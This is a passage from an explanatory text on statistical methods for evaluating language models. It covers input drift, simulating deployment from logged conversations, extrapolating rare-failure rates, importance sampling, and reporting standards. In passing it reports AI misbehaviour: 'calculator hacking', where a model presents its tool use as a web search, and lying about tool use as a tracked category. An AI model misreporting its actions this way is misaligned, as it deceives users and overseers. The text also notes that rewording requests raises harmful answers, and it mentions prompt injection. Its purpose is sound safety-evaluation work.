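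Lin and colleagues applied the method to GPT-4.1, using the MATH benchmark as the old distribution and two altered versions as the new ones. One version changes surface details such as the numbers, and the other changes the reasoning required. The standard adjusted estimate was too optimistic for both, more so for the second. Several of the smaller language models used to calculate weights treated the problems with changed reasoning as almost identical to the originals. A score that barely changes after reweighting is therefore weak evidence that the inputs haven't changed.

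The bound reached GPT-4.1's true performance once the omitted variables were assumed to be strong enough. This was certain to happen at some strength, and Lin and colleagues used the true performance to find it. An evaluator without answers from the new distribution has to guess the strength. Lin and colleagues suggest leaving out some measured variables, seeing how strong their influence would have been, and using that as a guide to the unmeasured ones. This is a sensible way to set a range, though the unmeasured variables may be stronger.

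### Replaying recent conversations

A developer with access to recent conversations can avoid much of this guesswork by testing on them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with the current model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast for the new model, which OpenAI compares with the rate in real use after release.

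OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) studied about 1.3 million conversations across four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The median forecast error was a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. An existing test built from prompts that had caused trouble before got 7 of the 13 right.

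The simulation did less well against a forecast that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, it was closer than that forecast in 11 of the 20 categories and no better on average. Williams and colleagues point out that it was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor in all of those categories. Nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

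The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment as well as on the older ones. Both runs used the same model and test software, so the difference between their results is due to input drift. The difference between the run on GPT-5.4's own conversations and real use is due to the test software, which didn't fully reproduce the live product. The software caused most of the largest errors. If it had fully reproduced the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

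Older inputs gave worse forecasts. Williams and colleagues' forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 when they used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 when they used recent conversations. Age may not explain the whole difference, since WildChat's users agreed to publish their chats in return for free access. Forecasts with that much error may still help an outside evaluator who has no logs tell common problems from rare ones.

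Replaying conversations keeps each question in its user's own words, so it avoids unrealistic paraphrases. However, it can't show how users will change their behaviour in response to the new model. The OpenAI sample also left out business accounts, API requests and conversations with attached files. Measuring accuracy takes more work than measuring misbehaviour, because logged questions don't come with correct answers.

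### Splitting a test by date

If the questions have dates, an evaluator can estimate the effect of drift by choosing templates and settings on older questions and testing on newer ones. A random split would hide the drift by putting questions from the same week in both sets. The test questions should extend past the last tuning questions by at least as long as people will rely on the figure, so a report that has to hold for six months needs at least six months of later questions.

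The questions should also be newer than the model's training data. Cetinkaya and colleagues sorted HuffPost headlines into nine news categories. They tuned their combinations of models on headlines from 2012–2015 and tested them on those from 2016–2018.

| System | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their combination of eight models | 77.2% | 78.1% | 81.0% |
| Combination tuned for average performance | 76.8% | 77.3% | 80.3% |
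| Mistral-Small-24B alone | 76.9% | 77.7% | 80.0% |
| Falcon3-7B alone | 69.2% | 66.0% | 70.5% |

The paper describes this as a test of resistance to drift over time, but accuracy didn't decay. Of the 14 combinations and single models with yearly results, 13 were most accurate in 2018, the year furthest from the tuning data. This is probably because the language models date from 2023 or later, so the headlines from all three years appeared before their training ended. Only the weights used to combine the models were set using data from before 2016. The worst-year accuracy of 77.2% is a fair summary of those three years, but it is weak evidence of accuracy on headlines that appear after a model's training ends.

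A worst-period figure is also a minimum, so it falls as the number of periods grows. If a model's true accuracy is 80% every month and each month has 200 questions, the worst of 12 months will average about 75% by chance alone. The report should therefore give every period's score and its number of questions.

### When to refresh the test

Checking the inputs regularly is better than replacing the test on a fixed schedule, because drift can be slow for a year and then sudden. One useful check is to calculate the effective sample size after reweighting the test to the current mix of requests. An evaluator who starts with 1,000 questions and needs the precision of 500 should add questions when this number falls below 500. In the two-type example, that happens when type 2 reaches 40% of requests. Adding type 2 questions restores the precision without discarding the existing questions.

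Reweighting can't detect new kinds of question, so someone also has to read a sample of recent requests and count those that fit no group in the test. A report that allows for a shift of 0.03 is no longer safe once such requests exceed 3% of traffic. A sample of 600 requests measures a 3% share to within about 1.4 percentage points. OpenAI lists product changes, new tools, world events and seasonal shifts as reasons past conversations may stop matching current ones, so each of these is a good time for an extra check.

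Williams and colleagues first sampled conversations from a long period to get broad coverage, but later concluded that the most recent ones might have been better. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more within one model's deployment than between one model and the next. Changes to the system prompt during a deployment may explain some of this variation. For a monthly product report, a reasonable compromise is to take most questions from the latest month and some from the same season a year earlier.

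### Separating drift from a model update

Rerunning an old test can show whether the model or its inputs changed, so the evaluator should keep a frozen set, in which the questions, wordings and scoring stay the same. If a model update and input drift happen together, it is best to test the old and new models on both the frozen set and current inputs. The results below are invented.

| | Frozen inputs | Current inputs |
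|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90% | 84% |
| New model | 92% | 83% |

Users see accuracy fall from 90% to 83%. Drift alone would have lowered it by 6 points (top row). The update raises accuracy by 2 points on the frozen set but lowers it by 1 point on current inputs. A team that reran only the frozen set would correctly attribute most of the drop to the inputs, but would wrongly conclude that the update had helped its current users.

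The top right cell is the hardest to fill in later, because providers retire old models. Shortly before switching models, the team should sample current inputs, run the old model on them, and save the answers so that it can score them again if the judge or the answer key changes.

Random decoding limits how small a change a frozen test set can detect. Suppose two runs of the same model on 500 questions give different verdicts on 20 of them. Those changes can go either way, so the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.9 percentage points. A change of less than about 1.8 points after an update could therefore be chance.

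A new system prompt, search tool or safety filter can also change results while the model and the inputs stay the same, as the errors in OpenAI's simulation show. Evaluators can usually detect this by running the frozen set both through the live product and directly on the model, with fixed settings. If only the product's score has changed, the cause is probably in the software around the model.

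A frozen set becomes less trustworthy if its questions leak into training data. Lin and colleagues expected GPT-4.1's training data to include the original MATH problems but not the altered ones, which would make its score on the originals a poor predictor of its performance on new problems. Keeping the frozen set private reduces this risk. When evaluators replace the set, they can run the same model on both sets to measure how much of the change in score comes from the questions.

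## Failures too rare to appear in a test

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on each request and receives a million requests a day. On average it fails once a day, and the chance of at least one failure on any given day is 63%. An ordinary test would probably miss this. If a test of 3,000 requests finds no failures, it shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, which could still mean up to about a thousand failures a day.

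Tests without failures can't show whether a model has improved either. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compared two versions of Qwen3-8B, one with extra training, on a piece of security-sensitive code. Two thousand answers from each version typically contained no failures. Telling the two failure rates apart took a few hundred thousand answers.

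An evaluator can learn more from the same requests by estimating each one's risk, the probability that a sampled answer to it fails. A risk of 0.1% is informative even if no sampled answer has failed yet. The worst requests are now at the top of the distribution, where risk is highest.

Among $n$ future requests, on average one has a risk above the $1-1/n$ quantile, so the highest risk among them is usually somewhere near that quantile. For 100,000 requests, this is the 99.999th percentile. The highest risk in a test of 1,000 requests is only about the 99.9th percentile. Such a test has only a 1% chance of including any of the riskiest 1 in 100,000 requests.

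### Extrapolating from the riskiest requests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate these unseen quantiles by extending the trend among the highest risks in the test. They first convert each request's risk $p$ to a score,

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p),$$

which rises with $p$ and converts back to a probability between 0 and 1 however far the trend extends. They then take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line,

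$$\log S(\psi)\approx a\psi+b,$$

where $S(\psi)$ is the share of requests that score above $\psi$. To forecast the highest risk among $n$ requests, they find the score at which the line gives a share of $1/n$ and convert it back to a probability.

The invented example below uses a test of 1,000 requests. The ten highest scores cover roughly the first two rows, and the other two rows come from the line.

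| Share of requests with a higher risk | Score | Risk, in failures per million answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.6 | 1.4 |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.3 | 47 |
| 1 in 10,000 | −2.0 | 620 |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.7 | 4,200 |

The forecast is sensitive to the slope. If the score rose by 0.2 per row after the second row instead of 0.3, the last figure would be about 1,200. If it rose by 0.4, the last figure would be about 11,000.

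The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maxima. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three standard distributions. In the tail of one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line. Jones and colleagues give an informal argument for expecting this form but do not prove that a model's risks follow it.

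They tested the method on two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions, using generated requests for dangerous information on 19 chemical and biological topics. In most of the tests, the risk was the probability of one fixed sentence. This takes little compute to calculate, but it misses answers that give the same information in other words. The alternative forecast, the log-normal method, used the scores of all the test requests, not just the top ten, and assumed they followed a normal distribution. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 is a factor of ten.

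| Test requests | Future requests | Straight line | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 2.15 | 2.10 |
| 100 | 90,000 | 1.33 | 2.77 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.29 | 2.03 |
| 1,000 | 90,000 | 1.21 | 2.51 |

Over all the settings, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50) for the straight line and 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the log-normal method. With 100 test requests and 10,000 future ones, the straight line had no advantage. The results for 90,000 future requests are less certain because the pool of 100,000 requests per topic allowed only one split of that size.

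The straight-line method was within a factor of ten in 72% of forecasts, which is rough but usable. Since the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, the other 28% must have been off by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the log-normal method, which is an advantage when underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates.

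In a smaller and more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. Their forecasts of the highest risk were off by 17 percentage points on average, or 0.17 orders of magnitude. But these risks were common enough to measure with a few hundred answers per request, so the small error is only weak evidence that forecasts of one-in-a-million risks would be accurate.

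The highest risk also differs from the chance that something goes wrong. If $p_i$ is the risk of request $i$ and each request gets one answer, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i).$$

In the example at the start of this section, the highest risk is one in a million, but the chance of at least one failure that day is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure. With 1,000 test requests, their forecasts were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude using the straight line and 2.5 using the log-normal method.

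### When extrapolation fails

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) splits the error of the straight-line forecast into three parts. The first comes from chance in which requests the test includes, and it usually makes the forecast too high when the line uses ten scores. The second comes from the true tail curving away from the line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The third comes from the riskiest kind of request being missing from the test, which makes the forecast too low.

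The hardest problem to detect is a kind of request that is missing from the test. Suppose one request in 10,000 is in a language that the model's safety training neglected. A test of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of containing none of these, but about a hundred will arrive among the next million. If the test contains none, the line through the ten highest scores describes only the other requests, and it can fit well even though these are missing.

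Real prompts seem to cause this sort of error. Schwarzer and Niekum took toxic prompts from WildChat and measured the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60. Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too low in only a third of cases, probably in part because they generated all the requests on a topic from a single instruction, which makes rare kinds of request less likely to appear. Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until its highest scores follow the line. That may help a developer, but not someone evaluating a finished model.

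A change in the distribution of requests causes a similar problem. A forecast for the riskiest millionth can fail if even one request in a million is new, and no developer can rule out a shift that small. Schwarzer and Niekum tested a model that had to keep a password secret, drawing the test prompts only from the mildest of four families and the later prompts from the other three. The squared forecast error rose from 3.08 to 13.83. Testing on recent conversations, as in OpenAI's deployment simulation, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

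Forecasts of the highest risk also assume that requests are independent. Suppose one text in a million always causes a failure, and a day's million requests consist of 10,000 different texts, each sent 100 times. The expected number of failures is still one a day, but the chance of any failure is about 1%, and a day with any failures will usually have 100. Attackers' requests are not independent either, because attackers choose each request after seeing the result of the last one.

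### Importance sampling

The forecast needs a risk for every test request, and measuring a small risk by direct sampling is expensive. Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing answers from a second model that fails more often, then correcting for the difference. If $P(x)$ is the probability of answer $x$ under the model being tested, $Q(x)$ is its probability under the second model, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ answers is

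$$\hat p=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Suppose the only possible failure is a single sentence, with a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the tested model and 1 in 10 under a second model. Out of 500 answers from the second model, about 50 will be failures. Each counts as 0.001 of a failure because the sentence is 1,000 times less likely under the tested model. The estimated failure rate of the tested model is therefore $0.05/500$, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 13% of that value. Sampling the tested model directly would take over 500,000 answers to be as precise.

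Real gains are smaller because failures take many forms, and the second model makes some of them more likely than others. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. They tested five open models on 313 harmful requests, and two of those models on requests that might lead to flattery or invented facts.

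The paper's comparison covers only risks that direct sampling could detect, because it used 10,000 directly sampled answers per request and left out requests with no harmful answers. If one of the 10,000 answers is harmful, the 95% interval for the risk runs from about 0.03 to 5.6 in 10,000, so the check is weak for the lowest risks. The paper also reports some estimates below one in a billion, which nothing in the paper can verify.

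The second model also has to produce every kind of failure that the tested model can. If it rarely produces one kind, the estimate will usually be too low, and the sample won't show what is missing. Reichherzer and colleagues found that reweighted estimates were accurate for short code expressions, which had only one kind of failure, but were sometimes far off for longer functions with several kinds.

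Using estimates that take less computation, Angell and colleagues measured how much the risk depends on wording. Grok-3 wrote 25 ordinary rewrites of each of 309 requests, and many rewrites changed the risk by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated risk was about one in a million in the original wording and 19% in the worst rewrite. Direct sampling supports the general finding. When Angell and colleagues drew 100 answers for each of 100 requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the requests in their original wording and 61% in their worst rewrite. They consider the rewrites generally equivalent to the originals but don't report what share are valid, and at least one printed rewrite drops the second half of a two-part request. Invalid rewrites alone are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

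They then put a random 30% of the 7,725 rewrites in a test group and used it to forecast the highest risk among the rest. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of test rewrites with a risk of at most $\tau$, the forecast chance that at least one of $n$ new requests exceeds $\tau$ is $1-F(\tau)^n$. The forecasts were close, but the test was easy because each request had 25 rewrites, and the random split put rewrites of almost every request in both groups. The result therefore shows that the method can predict the risk of new wordings of familiar requests. Testing it on new requests would require keeping all the rewrites of a request in the same group. The formula also assigns zero probability to any risk above the highest in the test group.

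### Repeated sampling and judge errors

Angell and colleagues also counted how many of the 313 harmful requests received at least one harmful answer. The table compares the count from one answer per request, generated without random sampling, with the count from 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request.

| Model | Harmful in one answer | Harmful at least once in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
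| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With fewer than about 1,000 answers per request, Llama gives harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen does, but with more answers it gives them to more requests. A report that ranks the two models by this measure should therefore give the number of answers per request and explain why that number suits the intended use.

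Judge errors add up over repeated answers, as they do over different wordings. If the judge wrongly flagged just 2 in 100,000 safe answers, about 18% of requests would receive at least one false flag, enough to account for Olmo's entire result. A rate of about 13 in 100,000 would account for Llama's. Angell and colleagues name judge errors as a limitation, but without a count of false alarms, these percentages could be well above the true ones. Judge errors are a harder way to explain the effect of rewriting, because the judge would have to wrongly flag nearly 1% of safe answers to produce the 61% figure from 100 answers per request.

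False alarms matter more than missed failures when the true failure rate is very low. A judge that misses half of all failures halves the estimated rate, but a judge that flags one safe answer in 10,000 makes a perfect model that handles a million requests a day appear to fail 100 times a day. A person can check for false alarms by reading only the flagged answers.

### Reaching rare failures in steps

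Another approach expresses a small probability as a product of larger ones. RareTrap, the system that Eshra and colleagues used to study extremely long and repetitive answers, needs only a model's prompts and answers. It begins with 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 whose answers are most severe. It then makes small changes to these prompts, discarding any change that takes the severity back below the cut-off, until it has 1,000 prompts again. Each round moves to a more severe group that contains a tenth of the previous one. If $F_1$ to $F_m$ are increasingly severe events, and $F_m$ is the failure of interest, then

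$$P(F_m)=P(F_1)\times P(F_2\mid F_1)\times\cdots\times P(F_m\mid F_{m-1}).$$

For Qwen3-14B, a failure was a repetition score of at least 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1. RareTrap used successive cut-offs of 0.382, 0.566 and 0.646, and 41% of the last group reached 0.99. The estimated failure rate was therefore $0.1^3\times0.41$, or about 4 in 10,000. This estimate used 3,700 answers. The same number of random prompts would be expected to produce only one or two failures.

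The steps require a severity score with intermediate values. Repetition can be scored this way, but a wrong answer to an arithmetic question may not be, and without intermediate values nothing guides the search toward the failure.

The estimate also applies only to the prompts that RareTrap generates from a language model's vocabulary. When Eshra and colleagues switched from Qwen3-14B's own vocabulary to that of the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, the estimate rose from 0.04% to 0.6%. The largest difference was for Nemotron-Nano-9B, whose probability of writing at least 20,000 tokens was 54.5% with one set of prompts and 0.93% with the other. Eshra and colleagues therefore warn against reading the results as failure rates in deployment. The results can still be used to compare models on the same set of prompts.

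In all four cases checked, the average of five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. The paper claims accuracy only for probabilities in the range tested, because checking much smaller ones would have taken too many direct samples.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that samples only from the model being tested and uses more of its computation on partly written answers that seem likely to end in failure. The method needs no second model, but it requires access to the tested model's internal states.

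Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, apply the stepwise method to the internal states of very small models to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. At these levels, importance sampling over inputs often found no failure and returned an estimate of zero. Their method generally did as well as or better than the strongest alternative when overestimates and underestimates were penalized equally. When underestimates were penalized heavily, the alternative, which tended to overestimate, could do better. An evaluator deciding whether a model is safe enough to release may reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate the probability of failure.

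## Writing and checking the report

The example below uses invented numbers to follow an evaluation from raw scores to published text. An evaluator wants to know how a model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test varies when developers word the instruction differently. A second language model writes the prompt templates, one per call, so that each is an independent draw. Before any testing, two people read the templates in order and reject those that change the task, until they have accepted 59 of the first 62 and rejected 3. Fifty-nine is the smallest number of templates for which the lowest score is a 95% lower bound on the 5th percentile.

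The model then answers the same 500 questions under every template, with random decoding turned off. The ten lowest of the 59 scores are

71.2%, 73.0%, 73.8%, 74.4%, 74.8%, 75.2%, 75.4%, 75.6%, 75.8% and 76.0%.

The other 49 range from 76.2% to 83.8%. The table gives the six lines to report and how a press release might overstate each one. "The generator" is short for "valid templates from this generator."

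| Line in the report | Tempting overstatement | Why it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy is 78.4% (95% interval 75.7% to 81.1%), for similar questions and the generator | "Accuracy is 78.4%, give or take half a point" | That margin treats the 29,500 answers as independent, but they come from 500 questions and 59 templates |
| The median template scores 78.6% (95% interval 77.8% to 79.4%), for these questions and the generator | "A typical user gets 78.6%" | Nobody measured which templates users choose |
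| The 5th percentile is at least 71.2%, with 95% confidence, for these questions and the generator | "The 5th percentile is 71.2%" | 71.2% is a cautious bound. The sample's own 5th percentile is its third-lowest score, 73.8% |
| The tail average over the worst 10% is 73.7%, for these questions and the six lowest-scoring templates | "Even bad templates score at least 73.7%" | Two of the six scored less |
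| The minimum is 71.2%, for these questions and the 59 templates tested | "The model never scores below 71%" | Another template from the generator has about a 1 in 60 chance of scoring lower, and templates from elsewhere could do worse |
| The model gets 42.4% of questions right under all 59 templates (95% interval 38.1% to 46.8%), for similar questions and these templates | "42.4% of questions are safe in any wording" | A question with no failures could still fail under up to 5% of the generator's other templates, and nobody reworded the questions themselves |

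The interval for the mean allows for the choice of both questions and templates. The success rates of the 500 questions have a standard deviation of 30 points, which gives a standard error of $30/\sqrt{500}=1.34$ points. The template scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which adds $2.5/\sqrt{59}=0.33$. Together they give

$$1.96\times\sqrt{1.34^2+0.33^2}\approx 2.7\text{ points}.$$

For someone who cares only about these 500 questions, the margin is about 0.65 points.

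The report gives 71.2% twice, once as the minimum over the 59 templates and once as a bound on the 5th percentile over every valid template the generator might write. The bound holds only because the 59 templates are independent draws.

The tail average has no interval because a bound that holds for any distribution of scores would be too low to be useful. The evaluator is 95% confident that at most 5% of templates score below 71.2%, but can't rule out that those templates all score zero, in which case the worst 10% could average as little as 35.6%.

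A short published version could read:

> The model answered 78.4% of questions correctly on average over 59 prompt templates (95% interval 75.7% to 81.1%). With 95% confidence, at least 95% of valid templates from our generator score 71.2% or more on these 500 questions. The model answered 42.4% of the questions correctly under every template. We varied the instructions but not the questions, and we have not compared our templates with those that developers use.

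### The fields a report needs

Readers can't check these lines without knowing how the evaluator produced them. The table lists the minimum fields, filled in for the invented evaluation.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Level of analysis | Template-level, except the share of questions right under all templates |
| Wording source | A named language model, one template per call, with the full request in an appendix |
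| Validity check and error rate | Two people rejected 3 of 62 templates before testing. A third person rejected none of the remaining 59 |
| Wordings per question | 59, the same for every question |
| Runs | One, without random decoding. A rerun of one template changed 2 of 500 verdicts |
| Scoring method | A script reads the chosen letter, and a person reads any answer where it finds none |
| Date and model version | The exact model identifier, and the first and last day of testing |
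| Quantile chosen in advance | 5th percentile, with the worst 10% for the tail average |
| Interval method | Standard errors over questions and templates for the mean, ranked scores for the median and 5th percentile, Wilson's interval for the share right under all templates |
| Drift assumption | Developers use templates in the same proportions as the generator writes them, and the questions stay the same |

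The rerun is included because turning off random decoding doesn't guarantee identical answers. *SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026) cites a study of 829 programming problems in which ChatGPT's code could still vary at a temperature of zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. Providers can also change a hosted model without changing its name, so the report should include the date as well as the version.

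The bound is still useful if the drift assumption fails by a known amount. For example, if the templates that developers use differ from the generator's by a total variation distance of at most 0.03, then 71.2% is a lower bound on the 8th percentile in use instead of the 5th.

### Three published evaluations

The next table uses the same fields for three papers discussed earlier: Cao and colleagues' study of worst wordings, the MMLU experiment that Polo and colleagues used to test PromptEval, and BenchDrift by Thakur and colleagues. It records only what each paper states or omits.

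| Field | Cao and colleagues | Polo and colleagues | Thakur and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level of analysis | Question-level | Template-level | Question-level |
| Wording source | GPT-4 | Rules that swap separators, spaces and operators | Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 |
| Validity check | People reviewed and revised every paraphrase | Not stated | GPT-OSS-120B, with no human check |
| Error rate | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
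| Wordings per question | 11, including the original | 100 | 20.2 on average, from 3 to 92; "roughly 13" elsewhere in the paper |
| Runs | Not stated | One score per template and question; repeats not stated | One, at temperature zero |
| Scoring method | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Right or wrong, using a public evaluation library | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as judge |
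| Model version | Stated | Stated | Stated |
| Test date | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Quantile | None; worst, best and average | 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles | None; worst and best |
| Interval method | None | None for the quantiles | Bootstrap over questions |
| Drift assumption | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

A result can be right even if a field in the report is empty, and some missing fields matter more than others. A missing test date matters little for a model whose weights anyone can download. It matters more for ChatGPT, although Cao and colleagues name the exact version, gpt-3.5-turbo-1106.

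The missing intervals are more serious, because a minimum depends on a few extreme results and so needs an interval at least as much as a mean does. In the checklist at the end of their paper, Cao and colleagues instead say that error bars are less relevant because the work is a preliminary assessment of worst-case performance. Thakur and colleagues give intervals for their main results but not for a comparison with prompt optimisers, which are programs that search for one good prompt. On 15 arithmetic problems, they report a worst-case accuracy of 26.7% for Llama-3.1-8B, which is 4 of 15. The Wilson interval for that runs from 11% to 52%. The model scored 86.7% on the original wordings and 93.3% with a prompt from the optimiser DSPy, a difference of one problem.

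A report should say more about the source of its wordings than the name of the generator. Cao and colleagues print the instruction they gave GPT-4, and one of its examples changes "I have this text" to "I possess this text", which few users would write. Human reviewers may have removed such phrases from the final set, but readers need to see the instruction to know to look for them. The paper also prints a pair of wordings that led Llama-2-7b-chat to give opposite answers about an email with the subject "Dermatologists don't like her!". The model answered that the email was probably spam under one wording and probably wasn't under the other. Printing such pairs lets readers judge whether the two wordings mean the same thing.

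The way evaluators select templates also changes what a percentile describes. Polo and colleagues built their MMLU templates by changing one feature of an earlier template at a time, so the templates are not independent draws and the 59-template rule doesn't apply. For their experiment with a judge model, they generated 10,000 prompts and cut them to 100 by deleting prompts that were too similar. This gives unusual wordings more weight than they had in the generator's output. They acknowledge that choosing the set of templates is now the key challenge and leave it to future work.

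### System cards and public evaluation suites

Developers publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. The word "robust" in a system card doesn't necessarily refer to paraphrase. In September 2026, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol". A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page. The comparison is about resistance to attack, so it isn't evidence of how either model handles reworded questions.

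Broad comparisons need similar care. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 24, 2026) states that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. The number of wordings and runs can differ between evaluations, so a reader has to check the fields for each evaluation behind a judgement like this to find out whether it depends on wording.

Using a standard evaluation suite doesn't settle these choices either. Ortin points out that HELM, a large public framework for testing language models, doesn't prescribe how evaluators should sample, combine or compare repeated answers. Two reports that cite HELM may therefore differ in how their evaluators handled random decoding.

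### SafeLLM4SE

SafeLLM4SE, which Ortin published in September 2026, is a proposed minimum reporting standard for language models in software engineering. It requires a measure of quality, usually the mean, and a measure of stability, usually the standard deviation over repeated runs. Every main figure needs a confidence interval. The report must also give the sampling procedure, model version, decoding settings, exact prompts, date, test version and number of tokens generated.

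Under the standard, an evaluator sets a minimum number of runs, a target width for the confidence interval and a token budget. After completing the minimum, they add one run at a time until the interval is narrow enough or the token budget is used up.

Ortin demonstrates this on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, using a high temperature to exaggerate variation between runs. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reached the target interval width after the minimum of 30 complete runs, with a mean of 93.35% and an interval of 92.94% to 93.76%. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B took 67 runs, with a mean of 82.38% and an interval of 81.88% to 82.87%.

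Ortin states that these intervals describe repeated runs on the same 164 problems. They are far too narrow for a claim about programming problems in general. Gemini's scores had a standard deviation of 1.10 points between runs, which implies a run variance of $164\times0.011^2\approx0.020$ per answer. The total variance of a right-or-wrong result at 93.35% accuracy is 0.062, so about 0.042 comes from differences between problems. On a new set of 164 similar problems, the margin of error would be about 3 points instead of 0.4 for Gemini, and about 4 points instead of 0.5 for Qwen. The 11-point gap between the models is still large compared with these wider margins.

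SafeLLM4SE covers repeated runs of a fixed prompt well, but it has no fields for the source, number or validity of prompt wordings, or for drift. Percentiles are optional, and the standard does not include a minimum or tail average.

Its stopping rule also suits means better than percentiles. Suppose the evaluator in the invented example had applied the rule to templates instead of runs, with a minimum of 30 templates and a target interval width of 2 points. The interval for the mean would probably have been narrow enough at 30. But the lowest of 30 scores is a lower bound on the 5th percentile with only 79% confidence.

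### evalci

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library, released in July 2026, for comparing models. The library takes a table with one row per answer and calculates confidence intervals, paired tests, corrections for multiple comparisons and the number of questions needed to detect a given difference. It can read results directly from HELM and lm-evaluation-harness, two widely used evaluation suites.

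Chandrahas tested it on the MMLU scores of nine models from a 2024 paper on Llama 3. Nine models make 36 pairs, and the more pairs an evaluator tests, the more likely some are to look different by chance. After a correction for this, three of the eight gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking were not statistically significant, including the 0.8-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. By a standard calculation from the published scores, each of the three would have been significant at the usual 5% level if tested alone.

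Only overall scores were public, so Chandrahas treated the models as if they had answered separate sets of questions. A paired test on the models' actual answers would probably find more of the gaps significant. But the analysis uses only one score per model, so it can't show whether another prompt template would reverse even a significant gap.

The library's results table has columns for the question and for repeated answers, but none for the wording. An evaluator could store the template number in the column for repeated answers and have evalci resample whole questions. The resulting interval, like any interval clustered by question, would leave out the error from the choice of templates. That error is only 0.33 points in the invented evaluation, but it would be larger with fewer templates.

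To get an interval for the share of questions the model answers correctly under every template, the evaluator would first reduce each question's results to a single pass or fail. Chandrahas does not describe an interval for a quantile or a tail average.
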